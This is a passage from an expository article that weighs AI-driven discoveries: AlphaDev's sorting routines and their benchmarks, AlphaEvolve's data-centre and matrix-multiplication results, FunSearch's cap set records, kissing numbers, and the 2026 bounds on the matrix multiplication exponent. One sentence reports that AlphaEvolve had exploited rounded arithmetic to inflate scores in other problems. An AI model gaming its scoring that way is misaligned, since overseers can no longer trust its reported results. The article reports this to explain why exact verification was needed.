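| 5 | 5.52 | 2.15 | −61.0% |
| 16 | 9.59 | 9.15 | −4.6% |
| 1,024 | 28.5 | 27.7 | −2.6% |
| 16,384 | 40.3 | 39.4 | −2.2% |
| 262,144 | 51.8 | 50.9 | −1.7% |

(The supplement doesn't label the times as "per number", but no processor sorts 262,144 numbers in 52 nanoseconds.)

A large sort typically splits the list into smaller and larger numbers, then keeps splitting each part until the parts are small enough for a short routine. Each time the list doubles, every number goes through about one more round of splitting, but the short routines do about the same amount of work per number. In the table, each doubling beyond 1,024 adds about 2.9 nanoseconds per number, while the saving stays at 0.8 or 0.9 nanoseconds. The saving is therefore a smaller share of the total time for longer lists.

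The results also depend on the chip and the type of number. For 262,144 numbers, the changes in running time were as follows.

| Type of number | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit whole numbers | −1.0% | −1.7% | No significant change |
| 64-bit whole numbers | −1.3% | −0.5% | −2.8% |
| Floating-point numbers | +1.2% | −1.6% | −0.8% |

On the Intel chip, the new routine for sorting five floating-point numbers took 71% less time than the old one, but the large sort that used the new routines became slightly slower. Users who sorted long lists of these numbers on that chip would have been better off with the old code.

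Most of the gain on short lists probably came from removing branches, not from AlphaDev's shorter instruction sequences. Its program for four numbers has 28 instructions, the same as the human benchmark, yet it took 57–75% less time than the old libc++ routine. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the instruction they saved. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already shown in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015) that branchless networks make good base cases for large sorts. Based on comparisons and swaps alone, theory predicted no real advantage, but the measured speed-ups were significant because the processor could run several instructions at once and didn't have to predict branches.

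The speedup also depends on the order of the input. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports tests of the routines inside quicksort, a standard method for large sorts. With routines for three to eight numbers, quicksort ran about 1.25 times as fast on random lists of 10,000 numbers, and the advantage shrank as the lists grew. On already sorted lists, quicksort with the routines for six to eight numbers ran about 1.5 times as fast, even with a million numbers.

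How much a program gains therefore depends on what it sorts. The website of djbsort, a sorting library by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, cites a measurement by Lukas Bergdoll which found that, during the compilation of 60 software packages, about half the sorting time was spent on lists of at most 20 items. For a program like that, AlphaDev's results for 16 numbers are more relevant than those for 262,144. The results for 16 numbers range from an 11% reduction in time to a 2% increase, so the gain is far below 70%.

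djbsort's measurements from February 2026 also cover whole libraries. The standard C++ sort is one of the slower ones, and the faster ones use vector instructions, which can process eight 32-bit numbers at a time. The test used whichever standard library was installed, so it doesn't show how fast AlphaDev's routines are, but it suggests that redesigning the whole sort can increase speed more than improving the base case of the old design. The base case still matters in the faster libraries. According to djbsort's website, several of them would sort large lists faster if they used djbsort for small ones.

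### What an isolated timing leaves out

A microbenchmark times one small routine as it runs over and over. For each measurement, Mankowitz and colleagues ran a sorting routine on 10,000 random inputs. They made 1,000 measurements across several machines and took the fifth percentile, because they assumed that most sources of noise only make a run slower. One such source is a cache miss, which occurs when the processor has to fetch something that isn't in its small, fast memory. The method is a sensible way to compare two routines under the same conditions, but cache misses also slow down a program that sorts three numbers occasionally, between other tasks. The fifth percentile is closer to the routine's best case than to its speed in such a program.

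When a routine runs repeatedly, its instructions and data tend to stay in the cache, which favours routines that use lookup tables. mimicry's vector routine sorts four numbers in 1.09 nanoseconds on average, using a table with 64 entries of 16 bytes each. The table would normally stay in the cache during a test of two billion consecutive sorts, but in a larger program other data may push it out. Fetching even one entry from main memory would then typically take many times as long as the sort.

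Longer code can cause a similar hidden slowdown. A routine with a separate section for every case may do well in a microbenchmark, where it has the instruction cache to itself. In a large program, it can push other code out of the cache and slow that code down, but the microbenchmark times only the routine itself.

Branches cause errors in either direction. A processor predicts which way a branch will go, starts on the instructions that follow, and discards that work if the prediction was wrong. Its predictions are often wrong on random numbers but usually right on sorted ones, because the branches tend to go the same way every time. Random inputs therefore make code with branches look slow. A benchmark that repeats a short list of inputs can make the same code look too fast, because the processor's predictions adapt to the pattern.

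This may be one reason tests of the same routine disagree. In the libc++ benchmarks, AlphaDev's three-number sort ran roughly two to three times as fast as the old one, whereas mimicry measured an average of 5.3 times. The two tests also used different chips and code to run the routines.

The position of data in memory can also change the result. Processors fetch memory in fixed chunks called cache lines, so a short list that straddles two of them may take longer to read than one that fits in a single line. This difference wouldn't show up in a benchmark that always uses the same well-placed list. The djbsort measurements use 64 lists, spaced so that most of them don't start at the beginning of a cache line. The tool runs eight times for each library and tries many sizes, including awkward ones. Bernstein also turns off overclocking, which lets a chip run above its normal speed, because libraries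 that draw different amounts of power could otherwise run at different clock speeds.

### Amdahl's law

Even a perfect measurement of a routine doesn't determine how much faster the whole program becomes. That also depends on how much of the program's time the routine takes. If a part takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the total time can't fall by more than the fraction p.

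Training Google's Gemini models requires a great many matrix multiplications, and Google's software divides each one into tiles to make good use of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size. The rule affects only how the work is divided, so a bad one could waste time but couldn't change the mathematical operation. Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix sizes that people used, timed candidate rules on real chips with half of those sizes, and kept the other half to test the result. The new rule made this kind of multiplication 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

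With s = 1.23, the multiplications take 1 − 1/1.23, or about 18.7%, less time. A total saving of 1% then implies that

p = 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5%.

Even if these multiplications took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter. This estimate is rough because the 23% is an average that may not weight each matrix size by its share of training time.

By the same calculation, if the short sorting routines take 61% less time and the large sort takes 1.7% less, the routines effectively account for about 3% of the large sort's time. A program that spends a tenth of its time on such sorts would save about 0.17% of its running time.

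Some of AlphaEvolve's other results come without a figure for the whole system's speed. AlphaEvolve made FlashAttention, the main routine of a widely used type of neural network, 32% faster in one configuration, and the code around it 15% faster. Without knowing how much of the total time each part takes, we can't work out how much faster the model responds to users.

A local improvement can add nothing to the finished system if a later step would have made it anyway. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the simpler version was correct. But Novikov and colleagues report that software used later in the design process independently found the same simplification, so the main benefit was finding it earlier.

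### Judging the whole fleet

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres had a score much closer to the intended goal, which was to reduce stranded resources. The scheduler chooses a machine for each arriving job. A machine that runs out of processors can't accept another job, so any memory it has left is stranded.

AlphaEvolve's rule calculates the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, x, and the share of its free memory, y. It then scores the machine as

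−(x + y + x/y + y/x)

and, other objectives aside, the scheduler picks the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free has x = y = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 5 processors and 160 gigabytes free has x = 0.8 and y = 0.1, and scores about −9. The job would leave that second machine with one processor and 144 gigabytes, much of which might go to waste. The rule only ranks machines that can run the job, so it can't make an invalid assignment.

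AlphaEvolve got its scores from a simulator that used past records of jobs and machines, not from the live system. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning rule on recent records that the search had not used, and Google introduced it across all its data centres. Later measurements confirmed the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing resources.

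That 0.7% is already a share of the whole, so it needs no conversion by Amdahl's law, which matters when comparing it with 23% or 70%. It also includes side effects that a test of the rule alone would miss, at least those that affect available computing capacity.

A measurement of a complete system can still be a proxy. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had reduced write amplification in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data the database writes to storage divided by the amount in the original request. Extra writing takes time and wears out storage, but databases of this type often reduce it by reorganising their files less often, which can slow down reading. To know whether users benefit, we would also need to know how long reads and writes take.

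### Why engineers still use microbenchmarks

A microbenchmark is practical to use inside a search. Trying hundreds of experimental sorting routines in a data centre is not, and a bad one could disrupt real work. Even repeated timing on a test machine was too slow for STOKE's search, so Schkufza and colleagues estimated running time by adding up instruction times.

Microbenchmarks are also easier to repeat than measurements of a company's workload, which changes from day to day and which outsiders usually can't rerun. Other people can run the same microbenchmark code on another chip, as Neri and mimicry did, and find out where a claimed advantage disappears.

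The greatest advantage of timing small routines on their own is that developers can detect small gains. On the Intel chip, timings of the large sort varied by 7–9%, but repeated runs still established a 1% improvement for 32-bit whole numbers. In a program that spends a tenth of its time on such sorts, that improvement would reduce the total running time by 0.1%. If the program's timings were equally noisy, detecting that smaller gain would take about 100 times as many runs. A team that accepted only improvements visible in the whole program would therefore reject many real ones, even though ten savings of 0.1% add up to 1%.

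## Records in one dimension and questions about all dimensions

A *transfer theorem* turns the score of one finite object into a bound valid for all sizes, so a computer can establish a result about infinitely many cases by checking only that object. For example, Strassen's method of multiplying 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications gives a bound on the exponent for matrices of every size. The cap set problem has transfer theorems too, but FunSearch's best-known record, a set of 512 points in dimension 8, did not at first improve the bound for all dimensions.

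### Multiplying cap sets

The general question is how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. In dimension n it has roughly Cⁿ points, where the constant C, called the growth rate, is unknown. C is at most 3 because the whole space has 3ⁿ points, and at least 2 because the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set with 2ⁿ points.

The simplest transfer theorem is that the product of two cap sets is also a cap set. The product of cap sets A and B contains every point that lists the coordinates of a point of A followed by those of a point of B. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to zero in every coordinate, modulo 3. If three points of the product add up to zero, so do their parts from A. Since A is a cap set, those three parts must be the same point, and the same holds for the parts from B. The three points are therefore identical, so the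 product is a cap set.

A cap set with k points in dimension d thus gives one with k² points in dimension 2d, k³ points in dimension 3d, and so on. It follows that

C ≥ k^(1/d)

| Cap set | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|
| 2 points in dimension 1 | 2 |
| 9 points in dimension 3 | 2.080 |
| 20 points in dimension 4 | 2.115 |
| 112 points in dimension 6 | 2.196 |
| 496 points in dimension 8 | 2.172 |
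| 512 points in dimension 8 | 2.181 |

Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in dimension 8 had 496 points, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). FunSearch found one with 512, but it is less useful for building large cap sets in higher dimensions than the 112-point set in dimension 6, known since soon after 1970. In dimension 24, combining four copies of the 112-point set gives about 157 million points, while combining three copies of the 512-point set gives about 134 million. A cap set in dimension 8 would need 540 points to do better than the 112-point set by this method, and 586 to beat the best lower bound on the growth rate at the time, 2.2180, which came from a more elaborate transfer theorem.

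### Admissible sets

That theorem combines several small cap sets instead of repeating one. An *admissible set* specifies how to combine them. It is a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s, all with the same length n and the same number w of nonzero entries. No two strings have their nonzero entries in exactly the same positions, and any three different strings have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2, in some order. The strings 022, 102 and 110 qualify, because their second entries are 2, 0 and 1.

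Each symbol stands for a cap set in dimension 6. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) uses a version in which 0 stands for a set A₀ of 12 points with one nonzero coordinate each, and 1 and 2 stand for sets A₁ and A₂ of 112 points each. Two points of A₀ and one point of A₁ or A₂ never add up to zero, because the sum of two points of A₀ has at most two nonzero coordinates, while every point of A₁ and A₂ has three or six. Three points, one from each set, can't add up to zero either.

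Replace the symbols in each string with points from their sets, in every possible combination, and suppose that three of the resulting points add up to zero. If they come from three different strings, some position has one of the forbidden combinations. If exactly two come from the same string, then at some position that string has a 0 and the third point's string has a nonzero entry. This gives two points of A₀ and one of A₁ or A₂, which is also forbidden. So all three come from the same string, and since each symbol stands for a cap set, the three points are identical.

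Each 0 in a string offers 12 choices instead of 112, but having many strings can make up for the loss. For any n, there are n admissible strings that contain a single 0, with 1s before it and 2s after it. Together they give n × 12 × 112^(n−1) points, which is more than the plain product, 112ⁿ, once n is at least 10. With n = 25, the growth rate is about 2.210, roughly what Calderbank and Fishburn had reached by 1994.

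Yves Edel improved on this in 2004 by combining sets twice. One can apply m strings of the single-0 kind to get a better replacement for A₀, and then a larger admissible set to combine the results. If the larger set has s strings, the bound is

C ≥ 112^(1/6) × [s × (12m/112)^(n−w)]^(1/(6mn))

For given n, w and m, the bound rises with s, so a higher score, meaning a larger admissible set, gives a higher bound. The table applies the formula to each successive record, with m chosen to maximize the bound. The last row comes from *X-evolve* (2025), another search in which a language model writes the programs.

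| Found by | Strings (s) | n | w | m | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edel, 2004 | 252 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 2.2174 |
| Tyrrell, 2022 | 330 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch | 792 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch | 3,003 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 2.2195 |
| FunSearch | 237,984 | 24 | 17 | 4 | 2.2202 |
| *X-evolve* | 1,270,863 | 27 | 19 | 4 | 2.2203 |

Tyrrell's *New lower bounds for cap sets* (2023) had given the first improvement in nearly 20 years, partly by using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. FunSearch's first admissible set, with 792 strings, already beat that result. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program that produced this set and noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. Rotating the positions within any group left the set unchanged. They then had FunSearch look only for sets with this kind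 of symmetry, and this much smaller search led to the larger sets.

The symmetry was a real discovery, since fewer than 1% of the complete sets with n = 12 and w = 7 have it. Three of FunSearch's five runs at this size found a complete set, and all three sets were symmetric.

The difficulty of reaching a record is evidently a poor guide to how much follows from it. The supplement to the paper by Romera-Paredes and colleagues reports that only 4 of 140 runs reached the record of 512 points in dimension 8, whereas all 15 runs on admissible sets improved the bound on C.

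A transferable score also has an upper limit. With n = 24 and w = 17, there are only 346,104 ways to place the nonzero entries, so no admissible set of that kind can have more strings. Even a set of that size would raise the bound only to 2.2217. A better search over the same objects could therefore gain little, and people needed a better theorem to improve the bound much further.

### Where the growth rate stands

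A large cap set gives a lower bound on C, but even a proof that it is the largest in its dimension gives no upper bound. An upper bound needs an argument about every dimension. Ellenberg and Gijswijt found one in 2016, using polynomials, and it gives C ≤ 2.7551. FunSearch raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest gain in 20 years, but this closed only about 0.4% of the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

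Multiplying copies of a single cap set can never close the gap completely. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that for every cap set, some cap set in a higher dimension gives a better bound. If the original has k points in dimension d, they build one with r × k^(2r−2) points in dimension 2dr, for any whole number r. The new set has more points than the plain product when r is greater than k².

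The gains are tiny. For the 112-point set, the best choice of r raises the bound by about 5 millionths. For the 2.2203 record, which rests on a far larger cap set, Hametner and Tyrrell calculate that the improvement first appears in the 452nd decimal place. They present the theorem as proof that some improvement is always possible, not as a way to find a worthwhile one.

A few months later, in September 2026, Eric Naslund announced a lower bound of 2.22175 for C. In November, Lu (2026) proved in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* that C is greater than 2.2292. Lu's improvement on Naslund's bound is more than three times FunSearch's entire gain.

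Earlier constructions required every building block to be a cap set, which limits how many points a block can hold. Lu's blocks contain lines. The construction colours each position of a string with one of two colours, so that two points with one colour and one with the other can't add up to zero there. The permitted colour patterns ensure that three points can add up to zero only if they all follow the same pattern. Lu then fills the remaining choices with cap sets, which remove the lines. The construction repeats in levels, each adding 1,000 dimensions.

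The filling step needs a lower bound on C as an input, and a higher input gives a higher output. Lu starts from C > 2, gets about 2.22887 from the first round, and feeds each result back in. After nine rounds the bound settles at 2.22920. A computer checks each round with exact integer arithmetic.

The blocks come from FunSearch's 512-point set. Lu deletes one of the set's eight coordinates, which makes some pairs of points coincide, and uses the 160 points where this happens as the core of a block in dimension 7. The record that was no use for multiplying cap sets helped raise the bound on C almost three years later. Lu needed the arrangement of the points, whereas k^(1/d) reflects only how many there are.

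Papers have disagreed about which lower bound on C was the record. *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024) credited Naslund with 2.2208. A year later, *X-evolve* presented 2.2203 as a new lower bound, and Hametner and Tyrrell still gave 2.2203 as the record in June 2026. Lu's bound exceeds both figures, so the disagreement no longer affects what mathematicians know about C.

### When the two sides meet

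In at least one similar problem, a small finite object achieves the best possible growth rate. Suppose someone sends words over a noisy line using five symbols, 0 to 4, arranged in a circle, and the receiver may confuse each symbol with either neighbour. At most two single symbols are safe to use together. But five two-symbol words are safe, for example 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43, because any two of them have different, non-neighbouring symbols in at least one position. Products work here as they do for cap sets, so the number of safe words grows at a rate of at least √5, or about 2.236, per symbol. Claude Shannon showed this in 1956, and László Lovász proved in 1979 that longer words can't achieve a higher rate.

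Nobody knows the rate for circles with an odd number of symbols when that number is 7 or more. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch on several of these circles. With 11 symbols, it raised the best known number of safe four-symbol words from 748 to 754. With 9 symbols, a single short program matched the best known results for every word length from 3 to 7. Those results are not equally useful, because the 81 words of length 3 give a rate of 4.327, while the 324 words of length 4 give only 4.243.

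A search can also improve an upper bound if it looks for proofs instead of examples. *A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent* (2026) concerns a constant that matters for the Kakeya problem, which is about sets containing a line in every direction. An AI search for examples had improved the lower bound in the eighth decimal place, but the upper bound had stayed at 11/6, about 1.8333, since 1999. In 2026, searches for proof certificates, which a computer can check exactly, lowered the upper bound to 1.8263.

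### One more sphere in dimension 11

The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions. In dimension 11, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until 2025, when AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Wikipedia's entry *Kissing number problem* gives an upper bound of 868, so the new sphere reduced the gap from 276 to 275.

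Kissing numbers grow exponentially with the dimension, but nobody knows the rate, so there is a question about all dimensions here too. No known theorem lets us derive anything about that rate from a record in dimension 11. Two arrangements can be combined by placing them in perpendicular spaces, because spheres at right angles never overlap, but this adds their numbers instead of multiplying them. Two arrangements of 593 spheres give only 1,186 in dimension 22, while Cohn and Li (2024) have an arrangement of 29,768 in dimension 21.

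Some arrangements carry over to other dimensions in a limited way. The older record arrangements in dimensions 17 to 21, which Cohn and Li improved on, were all cross sections of one exceptional arrangement in dimension 24. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) builds on an arrangement in dimension 48 so that enlarging one finite collection of lines improves the bounds in all 13 dimensions. The 593-sphere arrangement has no known use of this kind.

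Davis, who also commented on AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications, doubted that its improvement from 592 to 593 was significant with the upper bound so far away. This seems right about the number itself, and later results have supported it. Mikhail Ganzhinov, who had found the 592 arrangement, called the lower bound in dimension 11 "still quite weak" in HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* and expected it to go well beyond 600. By May 2026 it had reached 604.

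The better argument for such records is that they may reveal arrangements nobody would have thought of. Mathematicians usually look for symmetric ones, as Ganzhinov did, because symmetry narrows the search. Gabriele Nebe, who works on sphere arrangements, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that there may be structures with no symmetry at all and no good way to find them. The progress in dimensions 17 to 21 began when Anqi Li, then an undergraduate, looked for less symmetric arrangements.

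The way the record reached 604 gives this argument some support. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents post solutions to open problems and build on each other's work. Several agents had produced an almost valid arrangement of 594 spheres. Another agent replaced the score with a smoother one that was easier to minimise, which reduced the overlap from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then noticed that most of the inner products between sphere positions, which encode the angles, were close to simple whole numbers. Rounding them gave an exactly valid arrangement.

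The same technique led to 600 spheres. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres have 496 spheres in common, which suggested an underlying algebraic pattern. A search in a larger algebraic setting then found an arrangement of 604. So agents trying to add one more sphere did uncover structure, but only by examining the arrangements, since they could not have inferred it from the number of spheres alone.

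Something similar may be happening in dimension 12, where the record had been 840. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) cites a paper on the algebraic construction behind an arrangement of 841 spheres.

Finite objects also matter when somebody has conjectured that they don't exist. A single counterexample would have settled Erdős's question about convex polygons without a transfer theorem.

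### How hard were the records to beat?

A new record beats every earlier attempt, but for some problems there had been few attempts. Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's first results in 2025, people using FICO Xpress, a commercial program for general optimisation problems, beat some of them. The program takes a list of variables, equations and inequalities and needs no language model. Its quick success suggests that some of the earlier records had lasted because people had made little effort to beat them with modern software. The comparison slightly favours FICO Xpress, because its users already knew that values at least as good as AlphaEvolve's were possible.

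EinsteinArena, a larger sample, listed 15 problems in May 2026. For 13 of them, the best score that Bianchi and colleagues used for comparison was AlphaEvolve's. Agents had improved on 9 of those 13 scores within about two months. At least one of the nine AlphaEvolve scores was not a record to begin with, because people already had much better solutions to that problem. The other improvements vary enormously in size.

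| Problem | AlphaEvolve | EinsteinArena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat polynomials of degree 69 (lower is better) | 1.34093 | 1.28093 | 4.5% |
| Kissing number in dimension 11 | 593 | 604 | 1.9% |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.4556 | 1.4523 | 0.2% |
| Spreading 50 points over a sphere | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 | 0.00004% |
| Packing 21 circles in a rectangle | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 | 0.000005% |

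A change in the seventh or eighth digit may come from little more than a longer run or more careful arithmetic on nearly the same arrangement. A gain of 4.5%, however, means that AlphaEvolve's result was well short of the best possible answer. In either case, AlphaEvolve's record does not show that the problem was nearly solved.

Agents did not beat four of the 13 scores, including one for packing 26 circles in a square. This is weak evidence that those four are harder to beat, because Bianchi and colleagues don't control how much effort agents put into each problem.

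### From a pattern to a formula

Without a transfer theorem, people can still look for a pattern in the finite solutions and try to prove that it continues. It helps if the search produces a program that works for any size, because they can run it on sizes the search never used.

The 67-problem study by Georgiev and colleagues has examples of both success and failure. AlphaEvolve found small sets with a line in every direction, which led to a proof for infinitely many primes. The team also tried a tiling program beyond perfect squares, where it was not always optimal.

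AlphaEvolve had to produce 593 vectors, one for each sphere, in a single fixed dimension, and Georgiev and colleagues gave it a score that fell to zero when no spheres overlapped. The resulting list has no obvious counterpart in dimension 12, and the score would not have favoured an arrangement that had one.

Even agreement at several sizes can be weaker evidence than it looks. FunSearch's program for the circle of 9 symbols matched the best known number of safe words at five lengths, but the numbers for the four longest are products of smaller ones, so someone looking for a formula would learn little from them. There are 4 safe words of length 1, 18 of length 2 and 81 of length 3, and multiplying gives 81 × 4 = 324 for length 4, 81 × 18 = 1,458 for length 5, 81 × 81 = 6,561 for length 6 and 81 × 324 = 26,244 for length 7.

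*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still calls it challenging to turn such searches into general constructions and proofs. The paper's system, Qiushi Engine, raised the lower bounds in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55. It used several different mechanisms, including moving whole layers of spheres together and replacing the codes that fix the signs of their coordinates, so even these records don't come from one formula that covers every dimension.

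## How the matrix multiplication exponent was settled

Any scheme for multiplying small matrices gives an upper bound on ω, the exponent that describes how the number of operations must grow. If the scheme multiplies k × k matrices with R multiplications, applying it recursively to blocks, as with Strassen's method, takes on the order of n^(log_k R) operations, so

ω ≤ log_k R

| Products for 4×4 matrices | Bound on ω | Where it holds |
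|---|---|---|
| 64 (schoolbook) | 3 | Any arithmetic |
| 49 | 2.807 | Any arithmetic |
| 48 | 2.792 | Any arithmetic that allows division by 2 |
| 47 | 2.777 | Modulo 2 only |

Each *field* (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide) could have its own exponent, so the last row isn't a bound for ordinary numbers.

None of these bounds was close to the record. By 2025, mathematicians had lowered the bound to 2.371339 by another route, and a 4×4 scheme would need 26 products or fewer to beat that. In 2026, OpenAI established that ω is 9/4, or 2.25. Multiplying 4×4 matrices therefore takes at least 23 products, since a scheme with 22 would give ω ≤ 2.230. Even a scheme with 23 would prove only that ω ≤ 2.262, and the true minimum may be well above 23.

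Larger starting sizes can give lower exponents. According to *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (2026), the lowest exponent among exact algorithms with a starting size below 1,000 comes from a 44×44 scheme by Schwartz and Zwecher.

### The laser method

The better bounds came from computing many matrix products at once. Arnold Schönhage proved in 1981 that if r multiplications are enough for h separate products of m × m matrices, then

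h × m^ω ≤ r

With h = 1, this is the rule above. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gives a more general version in which the matrices can have different sizes. Suppose 24 multiplications were enough for four separate products of 2×2 matrices. Then 2^ω would be at most 6 and ω at most 2.585, even though a single 2×2 product takes seven multiplications.

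Strassen's laser method, from 1986, finds such collections. He used it to show that ω is at most 2.48, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). Later versions start from a table of coefficients that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd introduced. The table takes few multiplications to compute and contains several small matrix products, but these share entries, so Schönhage's inequality doesn't apply to them. The method combines many copies of the table, which gives a huge number of overlapping matrix products, and then sets some entries to zero so that the remaining products don't overlap. The bound depends on how many products remain and how large they are, and therefore on the proportions in which one keeps the different kinds of product.

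Coppersmith and Winograd proved an upper bound of 2.376 on the exponent in 1990. Over the next 35 years, other researchers lowered the bound by less than 0.005, to 2.371339. Alman and Vassilevska Williams made one of these improvements, from 2.37287 to 2.37286.

### Seven million variables

In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the bound to 2.371177 by choosing the proportions better. Their problem is to make a number Ω as small as possible subject to

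E + M × Ω ≥ 8 × log₂ 7

On a logarithmic scale, E measures the number of separate products that remain (h), M measures their size (m), and the right-hand side measures the number of multiplications they require (r). Without the logarithms, the condition is h × m^Ω ≥ r. Schönhage's inequality gives h × m^ω ≤ r, so m^ω ≤ m^Ω, and ω is at most Ω.

This reasoning holds for every choice of proportions that meets the conditions. A poor choice gives a weaker bound, but the bound is still valid for matrices of all sizes. So nobody has to show that the search found the optimum, which would be very hard with so many variables.

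The previous record used about 25,000 variables. Dupont and colleagues allowed one more level of recursion, which raised the number to about 7 million, and reorganised the calculation to run in parallel on a graphics processor. They started from random values and used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the variables slightly in the direction that lowers Ω. This alone improved the record by about 0.000097. They then had AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimisation program, scoring each candidate by the bound it produced. Each candidate started from its parent's best solution and ran for about five hours. The total improvement was about 0.000162.

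The search used rounded arithmetic, which AlphaEvolve had exploited in other problems. Dupont and colleagues therefore converted the final solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. Logarithms are usually not fractions, so they replaced each one with a nearby fraction, rounded so that the condition became harder to meet. This check could reject a valid solution but couldn't accept an invalid one.

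Dupont and colleagues expected larger improvements to require new mathematical ideas. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) similarly distinguishes developing new frameworks for bounding ω from finding good objects within an existing one. The August bound came from work within an existing framework, and a new framework followed within weeks.

### Packing polynomials

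OpenAI's proof that ω ≤ 9/4 is dated 2 October 2026, eight days after a companion paper with a bound of 2.258. Four days later, the company announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* a large collection of results from an unreleased model.

The proof starts from polynomials. Suppose one polynomial has *a* coefficients and another has *b*. Multiplying every pair of coefficients takes *ab* multiplications, but *a* + *b* − 1 are enough if one evaluates both polynomials at *a* + *b* − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point and reconstructs the product from the results. This applies to matrices because multiplying a polynomial by a number is the same as multiplying the row of its coefficients by that number, and one can build larger matrix products from such pieces.

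The saving comes from packing several problems into one polynomial product. Suppose we want to multiply A = a₀ + a₁z by two separate numbers, p and r, and also want the sum a₀q₁ + a₁q₀. Doing this directly takes six multiplications. Instead, take a very small number ε and form

E = p + εq₀z + εq₁z² − rz³

| Power of z | Coefficient in A × E |
|---|---|
| 1 | a₀p |
| z | a₁p + εa₀q₀ |
| z² | ε(a₀q₁ + a₁q₀) |
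| z³ | −a₀r + εa₁q₁ |
| z⁴ | −a₁r |

The z² row contains only the sum we want, multiplied by ε, so we divide it by ε. The other rows give the remaining four answers, apart from errors that shrink with ε. Because E has four coefficients and A has two, the product takes 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 multiplications instead of six. A standard technique of Dario Bini's removes the errors by combining the results for several values of ε. The extra computation doesn't affect the exponent.

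Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, generalises this trick so that c polynomial products give c + 2 answers. The price is that the packed polynomials are longer, by a factor of 1 + 3/c in his main example. He repeats the step in many variables to compound the gain. He also uses it in different roles, so that it reduces the number of rows, the number of columns and the dimension that the two matrices share. The result is a scheme of the same kind as Strassen's, which multiplies v × v matrices with r products. By making v large enough, Pass can bring log_v r as close as he likes to

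(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

| c | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.691 |
| 5 | 2.495 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |

With c = 10, the formula already gives a better bound than any from the laser method. For large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the value approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

OpenAI's proof uses Strassen's theory of the *asymptotic spectrum*, a family of numerical measures for comparing tables of coefficients, to show that the exponent is at most 9/4. The proof doesn't construct an algorithm, but Shpilka (2026) gives one in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI proved the bound only for complex numbers. Amanov and colleagues extended it to every field, as did Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*.

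### Did the records help?

The upper-bound proof uses no record for small matrices and no numerical optimum. Amanov and colleagues list its five ingredients: the link between polynomials and simple matrix products, the efficient method of multiplying polynomials, the packing trick, a way to exchange two products of equal length for a longer and a shorter one, and a way to separate products that share an input. All five are formulas that hold for whole families of sizes. Pass's version is self-contained and doesn't use the 48-product scheme or the August solution either.

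Older theory was much more useful. Bini's method for removing errors and Strassen's asymptotic spectrum both came from decades of work on the exponent. The model that found the proof may also have learned something from papers about small schemes, but no step of the argument relies on one.

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of these ingredients, under the rules the proof uses, gives a bound below 9/4. This result left open whether a different method could get closer to 2, which many researchers expected to be the exponent's true value.

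### The lower bound

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², had shown only that the number of multiplications must be at least a constant times n², and a constant factor does not affect the exponent.

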